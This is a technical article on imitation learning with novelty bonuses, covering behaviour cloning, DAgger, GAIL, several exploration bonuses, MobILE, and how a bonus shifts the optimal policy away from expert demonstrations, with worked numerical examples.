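# Novelty bonuses in imitation learning and the pressure to leave demonstrated behaviour

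## What does it mean to reward copying and novelty at once?

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert (a person or another program) who already acts well. The learner receives no score for the task itself. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Some designers combine the two by rewarding the learner for resembling the expert and adding a second reward, called a novelty bonus, for reaching situations it does not know yet.

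Suppose a program is learning to drive a car. At each moment the car is in some state (its position, speed and heading), and the program picks an action, such as a steering angle. The program's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The designer has a few hours of recordings of a careful human driver. The program earns reward for driving like the human, and more reward for taking the car to places it has rarely or never been. These two rewards are often compatible, but they conflict on the verge and in the gap beside the crash barrier. The human stayed in the lane, so a program that copies the human will rarely have visited those places, and driving there earns little reward for imitation but a lot for novelty.

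### Copying, and why small errors grow

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning. It treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy to them like any classifier. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, that low error on the states the expert visited does not guarantee low error on the states the learner's own actions lead to.

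Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify this. Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step of a T-step task. If errors did not affect later steps, we would expect Tε of them. But a single error can take the car somewhere that appears in no recording, and in the worst case every later step then goes wrong too. The first error can come at any of the T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T further steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, Tε is one mistake and T²ε is a thousand, or one at every step. This bound describes the worst case, but it is tight, meaning that in some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of T.

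The effect also shows up in practice. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where the kart could fall off at any point. The cloned driver did not improve with more recorded laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and hardly any showed a recovery from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The cloned Mario sometimes got stuck against one, a position the expert was never in.

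Online imitation remedies this by having the learner act in the environment during training, so that it encounters its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proposed one version, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the expert remains available during training. Training starts with an ordinary cloned policy. That policy then acts in the environment, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. These new pairs join the dataset, a new policy learns from all the data so far, and the loop repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track, though it could still fall during the laps used to collect data.

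DAgger's guarantee is weaker where the expert can't easily recover from a learner's mistake. The extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on states that the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u is small because the expert steers back within moments, but beside a cliff u can be as large as T, which makes the bound no better than the one for cloning.

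The other version of online imitation needs no live expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method usually called GAIL. It trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. The discriminator's output D(s,a) lies between 0 and 1, and in the paper's convention a value near 1 means the pair looks like the learner's. (Other papers often reverse this convention.) The learner's reward is −log D(s,a), so a pair with D = 0.9 earns about 0.1 and a pair with D = 0.1 earns about 2.3. The learner therefore earns more by moving towards pairs that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's. The discriminator then trains again on the learner's new behaviour, and the two networks continue to alternate. Methods of this type are called adversarial imitation.

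Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid it equalled the expert, while cloning never got past 60%. On Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much time in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward, because it has to find out by random trial which actions bring it closer to the expert, whereas DAgger can ask the expert.

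### Occupancy

What exactly should the learner match? The usual answer is occupancy, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state over a run:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s, and P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that the learner is in state s at time t. The discount γ is a number just below 1 that gives later visits slightly less weight.

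Occupancy is useful because the expected total of any reward r is Σ ρ_π(s,a)·r(s,a), summed over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same total under every possible reward, including the unspecified true reward. Murphy gives this as the reason a policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's counts as a good imitation. Each occupancy also belongs to exactly one policy, as Ho and Ermon point out, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy exactly is the same as the expert's policy.

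The comparison has to include the actions. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from recordings that lack the expert's actions, warns that matching the states alone does not in general produce expert-like behaviour. For example, if the state is only a car's position on a circular track, clockwise and anticlockwise laps have the same state occupancy.

A divergence measures how far apart two occupancies are. The basic one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q agree and grows as p puts weight where q has little. GAIL in effect minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that sums the KL divergences of the learner's and the expert's occupancies from their average. The objective also contains an optional term that favours randomness in the policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still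 states GAIL's goal in this form.

Much of the tension between copying and novelty arises because the learner has only a finite sample of the expert's behaviour. In a large environment, almost every state-action pair is missing from that sample, and Ho and Ermon note that exact matching would then prevent the learner from visiting any of the missing pairs, only for lack of data. A stretch of road may be absent because the human avoided it or because the recording stopped before the human got there, and the data look the same in both cases. A novelty bonus tends to be largest for these absent pairs.

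### Four ways to measure novelty

Novelty bonuses come from reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces them to optimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle that an agent should treat an option of uncertain value as better than estimated, so that it tries the option and learns more about its value. Adding a bonus b to the reward has that effect. Methods differ in how they measure unfamiliarity.

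**Visit counts.** If n(s) is the number of times the learner has been in state s, the bonus can be

b(s) = 1/√n(s)

The bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting visits works when states are few and distinct. A driving program that receives camera images would rarely get the same image twice, so nearly every count would be one.

**Prediction error against a fixed random network.** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, got round that problem with a method now known as RND. They take a neural network f with random weights and never change it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce f's output on the states the learner visits, and the bonus is its error:

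b(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small on states similar to those f̂ has often been trained on. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained f̂ on images of handwritten digits, a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training set rose, as a count-based bonus would.

RND predicts the output of a fixed, meaningless network instead of the next image because randomness can make the next image impossible to predict. A screen of static is never predictable, so an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image can sit in front of it for ever, a difficulty known as the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues saw a version of it in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a next-image bonus ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game repeats some actions at random, so the agent could not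 predict which side of the doorway it would land on. That agent averaged 400 points, while the RND agent averaged 8,152. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so chance in the game does not keep the RND agent's prediction error high.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two problems with RND. The method depends on a good initialisation of the random network, and f̂ eventually becomes so accurate that the bonus disappears. The second may not be a problem for an imitator, because a designer who wants the car back in its lane at the end of training will want the bonus to disappear.

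**Disagreement among models.** Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several models, five in their experiments, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each starts from different random weights and sees a different random subset of the data. With f_i for the prediction of model i, f̄ for the average prediction and k for the number of models, the bonus is the variance:

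b(s,a) = (1/k) · Σ_i ‖f_i(s,a) − f̄(s,a)‖²

The models' predictions vary where data are scarce, because little constrains them, and converge as data accumulate. This happens even when outcomes are random, because with enough samples every model learns to predict the same average. The static on the screen stays unpredictable, but the models end up with the same wrong prediction for it. The formula also doesn't use the actual next state, so the learner can compute the bonus for an action before taking it.

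**Distance to nearest neighbours.** Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, use a measure that needs no prediction. They turn each state in the current batch of experience into a feature vector y, find its k-th nearest neighbour y_kNN in the same batch, and set

b(s) = log(‖y − y_kNN‖ + 1)

A state gets a small novelty bonus if it lies in a crowded region and a larger one if it is isolated. Only states in the current batch count, so if the car spent all of last week on the verge but went there only once in this batch, the verge counts as novel again.

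### Novel compared with what?

As originally used, all four measures compare a state with the learner's own experience. They give visit-based bonuses, which usually shrink as the learner returns to a state. The same measures can instead compare a state with the demonstrations, which gives a demonstration-based bonus. Zhao and colleagues train a model on the demonstrations alone to predict the next state, and use its prediction error on the learner's own steps as the bonus. Because the model never trains on those steps, the bonus doesn't shrink with repetition, and the car's thousandth trip along the verge gets, on average, as large a bonus as the first.

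Whether a bonus is based on visits or demonstrations matters more than the choice of formula. A visit-based bonus conflicts with imitation for a while, in places that are new to the learner. A demonstration-based bonus continues to reward differences from the demonstrations, which are very nearly what an imitation reward penalises.

### The combined reward

With r_imit for the imitation reward (in GAIL, −log D) and b for a bonus of either type, the learner's reward is

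r(s,a) = r_imit(s,a) + λ·b(s,a)

The bonus weight λ sets how much novelty counts relative to copying. At λ = 0, this is plain online imitation. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) use the same kind of sum for reinforcement learning, with the task's own reward in place of the imitation reward. They caution that a bonus that persists can pull the final policy away from the best one for the task.

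Real systems depart from the formula in small ways. *CCPT* (Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues, 2022), an Electronic Arts project, trained agents to look for bugs in a large 3D game level by exploring near routes that an expert had recorded. Their reward is α times an RND bonus, plus (1 − α) times a GAIL-style imitation reward, plus a reward for reaching a goal. Dividing by (1 − α) gives λ = α/(1 − α), so λ is 1 when α is 0.5 and 9 when α is 0.9. The goal reward means this is not strictly imitation learning, but it is otherwise close to the driving program above. Zhao and colleagues add both types of bonus at once, but their λ multiplies only the demonstration-based bonus and leaves the nearest-neighbour bonus unscaled.

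A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of b, so a weight of 0.1 may reward novelty by very different amounts in two papers. The size of a prediction error varies between environments and over the course of training, so Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns.

There is another way to keep a learner near the demonstrations, and it can stand in for the imitation reward or sit beside it. The designer first fixes a reference policy π_ref, often a cloned one, and then charges the learner for departing from it. At each state the learner pays

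τ · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

where the dot stands for the whole range of actions. This is the KL penalty, and a larger coefficient τ holds the learner closer. Suppose the reference policy swerves 1% of the time in some state and the learner always swerves there. The divergence is log 100, about 4.6, so the charge is 0.46 at τ = 0.1 and 4.6 at τ = 1. If the reference policy never swerves, the charge is infinite. Murphy describes such penalties in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset and its value estimates are unreliable for actions that the data do not contain. He also gives a case where closeness is the wrong thing to ask for: if the policy behind the data acted uniformly at random, a learner that has to stay near it cannot commit to the single best action.

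The penalty compares actions one state at a time, so it constrains the car less than occupancy matching does. Many small departures, each with a small penalty, can bring the car to the verge. Once there, it incurs no further penalty as long as it steers the way π_ref would steer on the verge. If π_ref is a clone of a driver who never left the lane, its steering there is extrapolated from driving in the lane and may be wrong.

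## Why would an imitator need to explore?

An imitator most clearly needs to explore when the recordings do not include the expert's actions. Suppose the driving program has only video of a car on the road. The video shows how the car moved, but not what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. Behaviour cloning has no action labels to learn from, and DAgger doesn't work without an expert who can name the right action. The program has to try actions and find out which ones make the car move as it does in the video.

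*MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) studies this problem, which it calls imitation learning from observation alone. One approach is to train a model to infer the missing actions from pairs of consecutive states. This fails when two actions have the same result. If light braking and a lower gear slow the car equally, the video doesn't show which one the driver used. *MobILE* instead trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and an action, because that prediction always has a definite target. It also assumes that the task's true cost depends only on states, since a learner that never sees the expert's actions can't infer which of two equivalent actions the expert preferred.

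### How MobILE works

MobILE (Model-based Imitation Learning and Exploring) repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment for a while. The program stores each state, action and next state in a buffer, and fits the dynamics model to the buffer.
2. The program computes a novelty bonus from the disagreement between two dynamics models, h₁ and h₂. The disagreement is δ(s,a) = ‖h₁(s,a) − h₂(s,a)‖, and δ_max is its largest value in the buffer. The bonus is λ·b(s,a), with b(s,a) = min(1, δ(s,a)/δ_max).
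3. A discriminator f gives each state a cost, with higher costs for states that the learner visits more often than the expert did. The program subtracts the bonus, so a step costs f(s) − λ·b(s,a).
4. The program updates the policy to lower this cost. The policy practises inside the learned model, so this step uses no real interaction.

As a formula, the new policy is the solution of

min over π, max over f: E_π[f(s) − λ·b(s,a)] − E_expert[f(s)]

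where E_π is the average over the states and actions that policy π would visit according to the learned model, and E_expert is the average over the expert's recorded states. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so this is the combined reward r_imit + λ·b with r_imit = −f. The bonus is visit-based, because both models train on the learner's own experience. Kidambi and colleagues found that using more than two models helped little or not at all.

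The bonus doesn't depend on f, so it doesn't affect the choice of discriminator and acts only on the policy. Suppose the discriminator gives a penalty of 0.8 for driving on a stretch of verge that never appears in the video. At first the two models' predictions of how the car handles there differ, and the bonus is 0.7, so the net penalty is only 0.1. After many visits the bonus has fallen to 0.05 and the net penalty has risen to 0.75. Where the models' predictions already match, the learner receives nearly the full penalty from the start. The requirement to match the expert's states is therefore loose only where the model is uncertain, and it tightens as the model improves.

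The guarantee for MobILE rests on optimism. Let σ(s,a) be an upper limit on the model's error, and T the number of steps in an episode. The theoretical version of the bonus is roughly T·σ(s,a), which covers the most that a wrong prediction could cost over the rest of the episode. Every policy then looks at least as cheap in the model as it really is, and that includes the expert's. The program picks the policy that looks cheapest, so its apparent cost is no higher than the expert's real cost, apart from an error due to the limited sample of expert states. If the policy does much worse than that in reality, it must have gone somewhere the model was uncertain, and the program now has data from that place. With a finite number of states and actions, there is only so much uncertainty to remove. After K episodes and with N expert samples, the expected gap between the best policy so far and the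 expert is at most of order

T³·S·√A/√K + T·√(log|F|/N)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and |F| the number of candidate discriminators. More driving shrinks the first term and more video shrinks the second.

### The price of hidden actions

Kidambi and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid this search. Their proof uses a row of A slot machines with different average payouts, where the expert always plays the best one. The learner sees an unlimited record of the expert's winnings but not which machine produced them, so it knows the best machine's exact average payout but can't tell from the record which machine that is.

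To make the search hard, suppose the best machine pays Δ on average, the others pay zero on average, and each machine's payouts have variance 1. Telling a good machine from a bad one takes about 1/Δ² plays, so checking all A machines takes about A/Δ². If Δ is ¼·√(A/K), that is 16K plays, but the learner has only K. For any strategy the learner follows, there is some choice of best machine for which it earns at least √(AK)/16 less in total than an expert who always plays that machine.

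This produces an exponential gap between the two kinds of imitation in how their requirements grow with the number of possible actions, A. When the recordings include actions, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs for a given accuracy grows with log A. When they don't, the number of interactions needed grows with A itself. Going from a thousand possible actions to a million doubles the demonstrations needed in the first case and multiplies the interactions needed in the second by a thousand. Demonstrations and interactions are different resources, but no quantity of demonstrations can replace the interactions in the second case.

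Kidambi and colleagues also conclude that the exploration has to be systematic, based on an older result about slot-machine problems. Over K plays, a learner that explores by sometimes playing at random loses on the order of K^(2/3) in total, while an optimistic learner loses on the order of √K. For a million plays, ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 against 1,000. These totals count the losses during learning. A learner that only has to name a good machine at the end could play them all equally often and do almost as well as the optimistic learner, so this result alone is weak evidence that an imitator needs a novelty bonus to end up with a good policy.

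The case for a novelty bonus is stronger in longer tasks. If reaching some place takes 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row, a learner that chooses at random gets there about once in a million attempts. A learner with a bonus for unfamiliar states can get a little further along the route each time.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, found a similar separation in tasks with no fixed length. Their example has two states, and the learner knows from unlimited expert data which one is good but still has to find the action that leads there. To come within ε of the expert's performance, any method needs at least on the order of d/((1−γ)²ε²) episodes, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and γ is the discount factor. The number of episodes their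 algorithm needs also grows as 1/ε², but it depends more steeply on d and γ.

That algorithm adds a second kind of optimism to the bonus, because bonuses in barely explored regions can be so large that the value estimates grow without limit. It treats an uncertain action as if it might lead to an imaginary "heaven", a state that gives the maximum reward forever. The more uncertain the action, the more probability the algorithm assigns to heaven and the less weight it gives to the bonus. Because heaven has a fixed value, the estimates stay bounded.

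In 2021, Kidambi and colleagues tested the bonus by running MobILE with and without it on simulated control tasks, averaging over five runs. Without the bonus, the learner explored only through randomness in the policy's choice of actions, and it either took longer to match the expert or never did. With the bonus, it solved most of the tasks with less interaction. The tasks were small even for 2021, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. MobILE did about as well as cloning on them, although cloning had access to the expert's actions. Cloning does well on these tasks because the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a version of the cart task with random disturbances, cloning failed and MobILE succeeded.

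### Exploring when the actions are in the recordings

If the recordings include the steering and the pedals, the slot-machine argument no longer applies, because the learner can see which machine the expert played. But the learner can still drift off the expert's path. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) argue in *Online Apprenticeship Learning* that randomness in the environment and a shortage of demonstrations can both take a learner far from anything the expert did. Cloning does not determine what the policy does there. To match the expert's occupancy, the learner must get back to the path, which requires learning how the environment responds to its actions in those unfamiliar places.

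Their algorithm alternates between two small updates. One improves the policy under the current costs, with an optimistic bonus for state-action pairs that the learner has seldom tried. The other moves the costs towards ones under which the learner does worse than the expert. Shani and colleagues measure success by regret, the learner's total shortfall against the expert over K episodes under the cost function that makes this shortfall largest. They prove that regret grows no faster than √K, plus an error proportional to K that depends on the number of demonstrations. Per episode, the √K term shrinks as 1/√K, but the demonstration error stays the same however long the learner explores, because exploration yields no further information about the expert.

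That proof covers environments with a limited number of distinct states. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, extended such guarantees to much broader classes of functions, making them relevant to neural networks. Their method, OPT-AIL, makes its value estimates optimistic by adding a term that favours higher values when it fits them to the data.

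In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) apply optimism to the dynamics instead. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, keeps every dynamics model that fits the learner's experience nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy and model that together give the highest predicted reward. In their analysis, the demonstrations are used to estimate the reward and the interaction is used to estimate the dynamics. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, and the number of episodes grows mainly with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. Both also grow with the variance of the total reward, so predictable environments need fewer of both.

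Li and colleagues compared MB-AIL with three other methods on simulated walking and hopping tasks, giving each method 64 expert trajectories and averaging over three runs:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

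MB-AIL also needed less interaction than OPT-AIL to reach its best performance. On Hopper, for example, it took about 60,000 steps, compared with 210,000 for OPT-AIL. The results favour online imitation over cloning on all three tasks. They are weaker evidence that optimism helps, because the methods differ in several ways. GAIL has no optimistic bonus and still beat cloning on every task, and MB-AIL's advantage on Humanoid could come from its learned model.

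These guarantees show that optimistic exploration is enough for good imitation. Whether it is necessary is a separate matter, on which Li and colleagues have a partial result. They construct a family of environments in which any method needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

σ²·(log|P|)²·e^(−N)/ε²

where σ² is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy, |P| is the number of candidate dynamics models and N is the number of demonstrations. The factor e^(−N) means that each further demonstration divides the requirement by about 2.7, and ten divide it by about 22,000. With few demonstrations, MB-AIL's use of interaction is close to the best possible.

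However, the same theorem also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, of order σ²/ε². With σ² = 0.1, log|P| = 100 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constant factors, the interaction requirement disappears at about 21 demonstrations, but the learner needs about 100,000 regardless. So for high accuracy, the theorem doesn't show that a learner with enough demonstrations has to interact at all.

### Ways to explore less

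The strongest argument against a general need for exploration comes from cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the log loss, which penalises the learner by −log π(a|s) for each expert action a. As *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, the clone's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N with N demonstrations if the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, but can shrink as slowly as 1/√N if the expert acts partly at random. Neither case requires any interaction with the environment. Zhou and colleagues, whose own algorithm (Dually Regularized AIL) explores with a bonus, accept that this rules out any universal claim that imitators must interact.

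This is consistent with the T²ε bound for cloning, under which mistakes can multiply over a long task. The older bound starts from an error rate per step, whereas Foster, Block and Misra analyse whole trajectories. With a deterministic expert, the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode is at most of order log|Π|/N, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Even if every departure ruins the whole episode, the expected loss is at most that probability times the total reward available.

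The result does assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates. A person steering a kart may not meet that condition, so the result is compatible with the kart that kept falling off the track however many laps the clone learned from. The number of candidates also matters, and a large network can represent many policies. Li and colleagues found that halving the width of MB-AIL's reward network on the Walker2d task barely changed the score (from 4,170 to 4,110), but cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 reduced it to 705. They take this as support for the view that rewards are usually simpler than policies. When rewards are simpler, adversarial imitation can work with fewer demonstrations than cloning.

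Cloning has the advantage when the expert is simple and deterministic but the environment is noisy. It only has to match the expert's actions, while an adversarial imitator has to match the expert's occupancy, and its estimate of that occupancy includes the environment's noise. On a gusty day, two recordings of the same driver could show the car in quite different places, even though the driver reacted to every gust by the same rule.

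Other methods interact with the environment but search less of it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) start training episodes from states in the demonstrations. Take again the route with 20 left-or-right choices. From the expert's last state before the goal, a random choice succeeds half the time. Once the learner knows the last choice, it can start one state earlier and learn the one before. The effort grows in proportion to the number of choices, whereas a random search from the beginning would take about 2²⁰ attempts. Swamy and colleagues prove that restarts can give an exponential saving of this kind. However, the designer must be able to put the learner into any expert state, which is easy in many simulators but impossible when the state is a real car halfway round a bend at speed.

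HyPE, an algorithm from *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), trains the policy on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own instead of using restarts. The learner therefore gets information about good states before it can reach them by itself. This requires the expert's actions. Restarts need only the expert's states, but the learner must still search for the right actions when the expert's are hidden. In the slot-machine example, there is only one state to restart from, and the learner still has to find the right machine.

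### When a novelty reward misses what matters

Even when an imitator needs to explore, a novelty bonus helps only if it leads the learner to useful information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that it may not. (An intrinsic reward, such as a novelty bonus, is one that the agent computes from its own experience.) They describe a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank. In play mode, the display never shows this, but it responds to button presses with digits and colours, partly at random, by a rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

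Inspecting is the better way to gather information. An agent that inspected can reproduce anything play mode would have shown by flipping coins according to the known rule and copying what it heard from the alarm. An agent that chose to play can't recover the answer it missed, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. If a policy inspects with probability s, its worst-case error in reproducing the answer is (1−s)/2 after any finite time. A policy that never inspects has a worst-case error of ½, which is no better than guessing.

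Several common intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour play:

- A count-based bonus on observations pays more when they are varied. A blank display gives almost the same observation every time. Over any fixed period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection.
- A reward for surprise, meaning observations to which the agent's forecast gave a low probability, pays out for every coin flip on the display. This is the noisy-TV problem again.
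- Empowerment, a reward for having influence over future observations, favours play because the buttons change the display only in that mode.

Rewards for information gain do better because they depend on changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, and the coin flips don't change those beliefs. On the alarm machine, a policy that maximises information gain inspects, over any finite period and under any discount factor below 1. MobILE's disagreement bonus should act similarly here, since it also fades on pure noise.

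Rewarding changes in belief isn't always enough, because it matters how the changes are measured. Viteri and colleagues give a second example with four hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so it favours the better one. But a reward equal to the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds favours the second option. Each bit learned separately moves half the probability from the worlds it rules out to those that remain, for a reward of 1, so three bits in sequence give 3. Learning all four at once gives only 1.875, because the reward depends on the total movement in beliefs along the way.

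Viteri and colleagues also show when such rewards are reliable. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent assigns each a starting probability, and the total reward equals the expected change in a single score of the agent's beliefs. If that score is continuous and strictly convex (roughly, it is higher when beliefs are more definite), a policy that gathers strictly more information always earns more. Undiscounted information gain meets the condition, but the sum of absolute changes doesn't.

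The finite number of worlds matters. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds, because the alarm could ring after any delay, and every policy on it earns the same 2 bits of information gain over an unlimited time without a discount. Waiting eventually reveals any alarm that rings, and the doubt remaining after a long silence adds almost nothing to the average. Viteri and colleagues construct another score that also handles infinitely many worlds, but they prove that no general algorithm can compute it.

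The analysis concerns the policies that maximise each reward, so a learner may still pick up the missing information by chance during training. The analysis also leaves out demonstrations, which could change the outcome. If the expert always inspected in the demonstrations, an imitation reward would favour inspection, and a count-based bonus with a large enough weight would draw the learner away from it.

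## How does a novelty bonus move the best policy away from the demonstrations?

Adding a novelty bonus to an imitation reward can change which policy is best. More training does not undo this change, because it brings the learner closer to the policy that scores highest on the combined reward. The size of the change depends on how the designer penalises departures from the expert and whether the bonus fades as the learner gains experience.

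### A worst-case penalty gives a sudden switch

ILDE (Imitation Learning with Double Exploration), the method of Zhao and colleagues, has the bonus written into its objective:

min over π, max over r: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) − λ·Int(π)

Here J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode under the reward function r, and π_E is the expert's policy. Int(π) is the expected total of the demonstration-based bonus, which is the prediction error of a model trained only on the demonstrations. The maximum is taken over a set of reward functions with values between −1 and 1, and it selects the one under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert. Without the bonus, a learner that copies the expert exactly has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Zhao and colleagues describe the best policy with the bonus as "non-trivially different" from the expert's.

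A one-step example shows how the two can come apart. The car reaches a fork where the expert always goes left. The model predicts the left road perfectly, so going left earns no bonus, while going right earns u. Suppose the learner goes right with probability q. The worst-case reward is 1 for left and −1 for right, under which the expert earns 1 and the learner earns 1 − 2q. The gap is 2q, the learner collects λqu in bonus, and its loss is

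q·(2 − λu)

If λu is below 2, any chance of going right increases the loss, so the best policy is to copy the expert. If λu is above 2, the loss falls as q rises, so the best policy is to always go right. With u = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 4. At λ = 3.9 the learner copies the expert perfectly, and at λ = 4.1 it never takes the expert's road. If the left road also earned a bonus, u would stand for the difference between the two bonuses.

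The switch comes at 2 because the rewards for left and right can differ by at most 2. A weaker adversary can offset less of the bonus. Zhao and colleagues mention the option of allowing only reward functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between state-action pairs. If left and right are 0.3 apart, the learner then leaves the expert's road as soon as λu passes 0.3. The model's prediction error is often small that close to the demonstrations too, so the outcome depends on whether the error or the allowed reward difference grows faster with distance.

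The jump from never to always is a result of the bounded worst-case reward. With GAIL's objective, the sum of the two KL divergences from the average, the change at the same fork is gradual. The marginal cost of going right is log((2−q)/(1−q)), which starts at log 2 and grows without limit as q approaches 1. Setting it equal to λu gives

q = 1 − 1/(e^(λu) − 1), if λu is above log 2 (about 0.69), and q = 0 otherwise

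The learner goes right 42% of the time at λu = 1, 84% at λu = 2 and 95% at λu = 3. The bonus still has no effect below a threshold, but above it the learner always has some chance of going left.

In longer tasks, there is a limit to how much the bonus can cost. Copying the expert is always an option, so the best policy π* cannot have a higher loss than the expert's own policy. It follows that, under every reward function in the set, π* falls short of the expert by at most

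λ·(Int(π*) − Int(π_E))

If the best policy collects 0.1 more bonus than the expert on each of 100 steps, and λ is 1, its total reward is at most 10 below the expert's, where total rewards range from −100 to 100. This bound holds for the true reward only if the true reward is in the set of reward functions the learner considers. The learner may also do better than the expert, as ILDE is designed to do, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on a task where seeking novelty helps.

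They also prove that a theoretical version of ILDE approaches π*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret over T episodes of H steps is at most of order

H^(8/3)·(d·log M)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + ε_E·T

where M is the effective number of candidate value functions and d (the generalised eluder dimension) measures how long new experience can go on revealing differences between them. ε_E is the error in estimating the expert's returns from a limited number of demonstrations. Per episode, the first term shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many episodes, and the second does not shrink at all.

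Regret here is the gap to π*, so a learner with almost no regret can still be far from the expert. The theoretical algorithm uses ILDE's other bonus, the visit-based one, only for optimism, to find π* faster. That bonus does not appear in the objective. The proof does not extend to the neural-network version that Zhao and colleagues tested, in which the nearest-neighbour bonus is part of the reward.

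### A KL penalty gives a gradual shift

Dually Regularized AIL, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, combines an adversarial reward with a KL penalty towards a reference policy π_ref. In each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step to estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, minus later KL charges. It adds a visit-based bonus b to each estimate, limits the result to a fixed range, and sets the policy to

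π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy then acts for one episode, and the algorithm updates the adversarial reward.

This formula gives the exact policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty. At the optimum, Q(s,a) − τ·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) must be the same for every action, since otherwise the learner could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Solving for π gives the exponential.

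If everything else is equal, the bonus therefore multiplies an action's odds under the reference policy by e^(b/τ). Suppose the reference policy swerves with probability 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. A bonus of b/τ = 3 multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to about 0.17. At b/τ = 5, the odds rise by a factor of 148 and the probability rises to 0.60. Any positive bonus makes the swerve more likely, but no finite bonus makes it certain. The learner never swerves if the reference policy never does, but a neural network that outputs action probabilities normally gives every action some chance.

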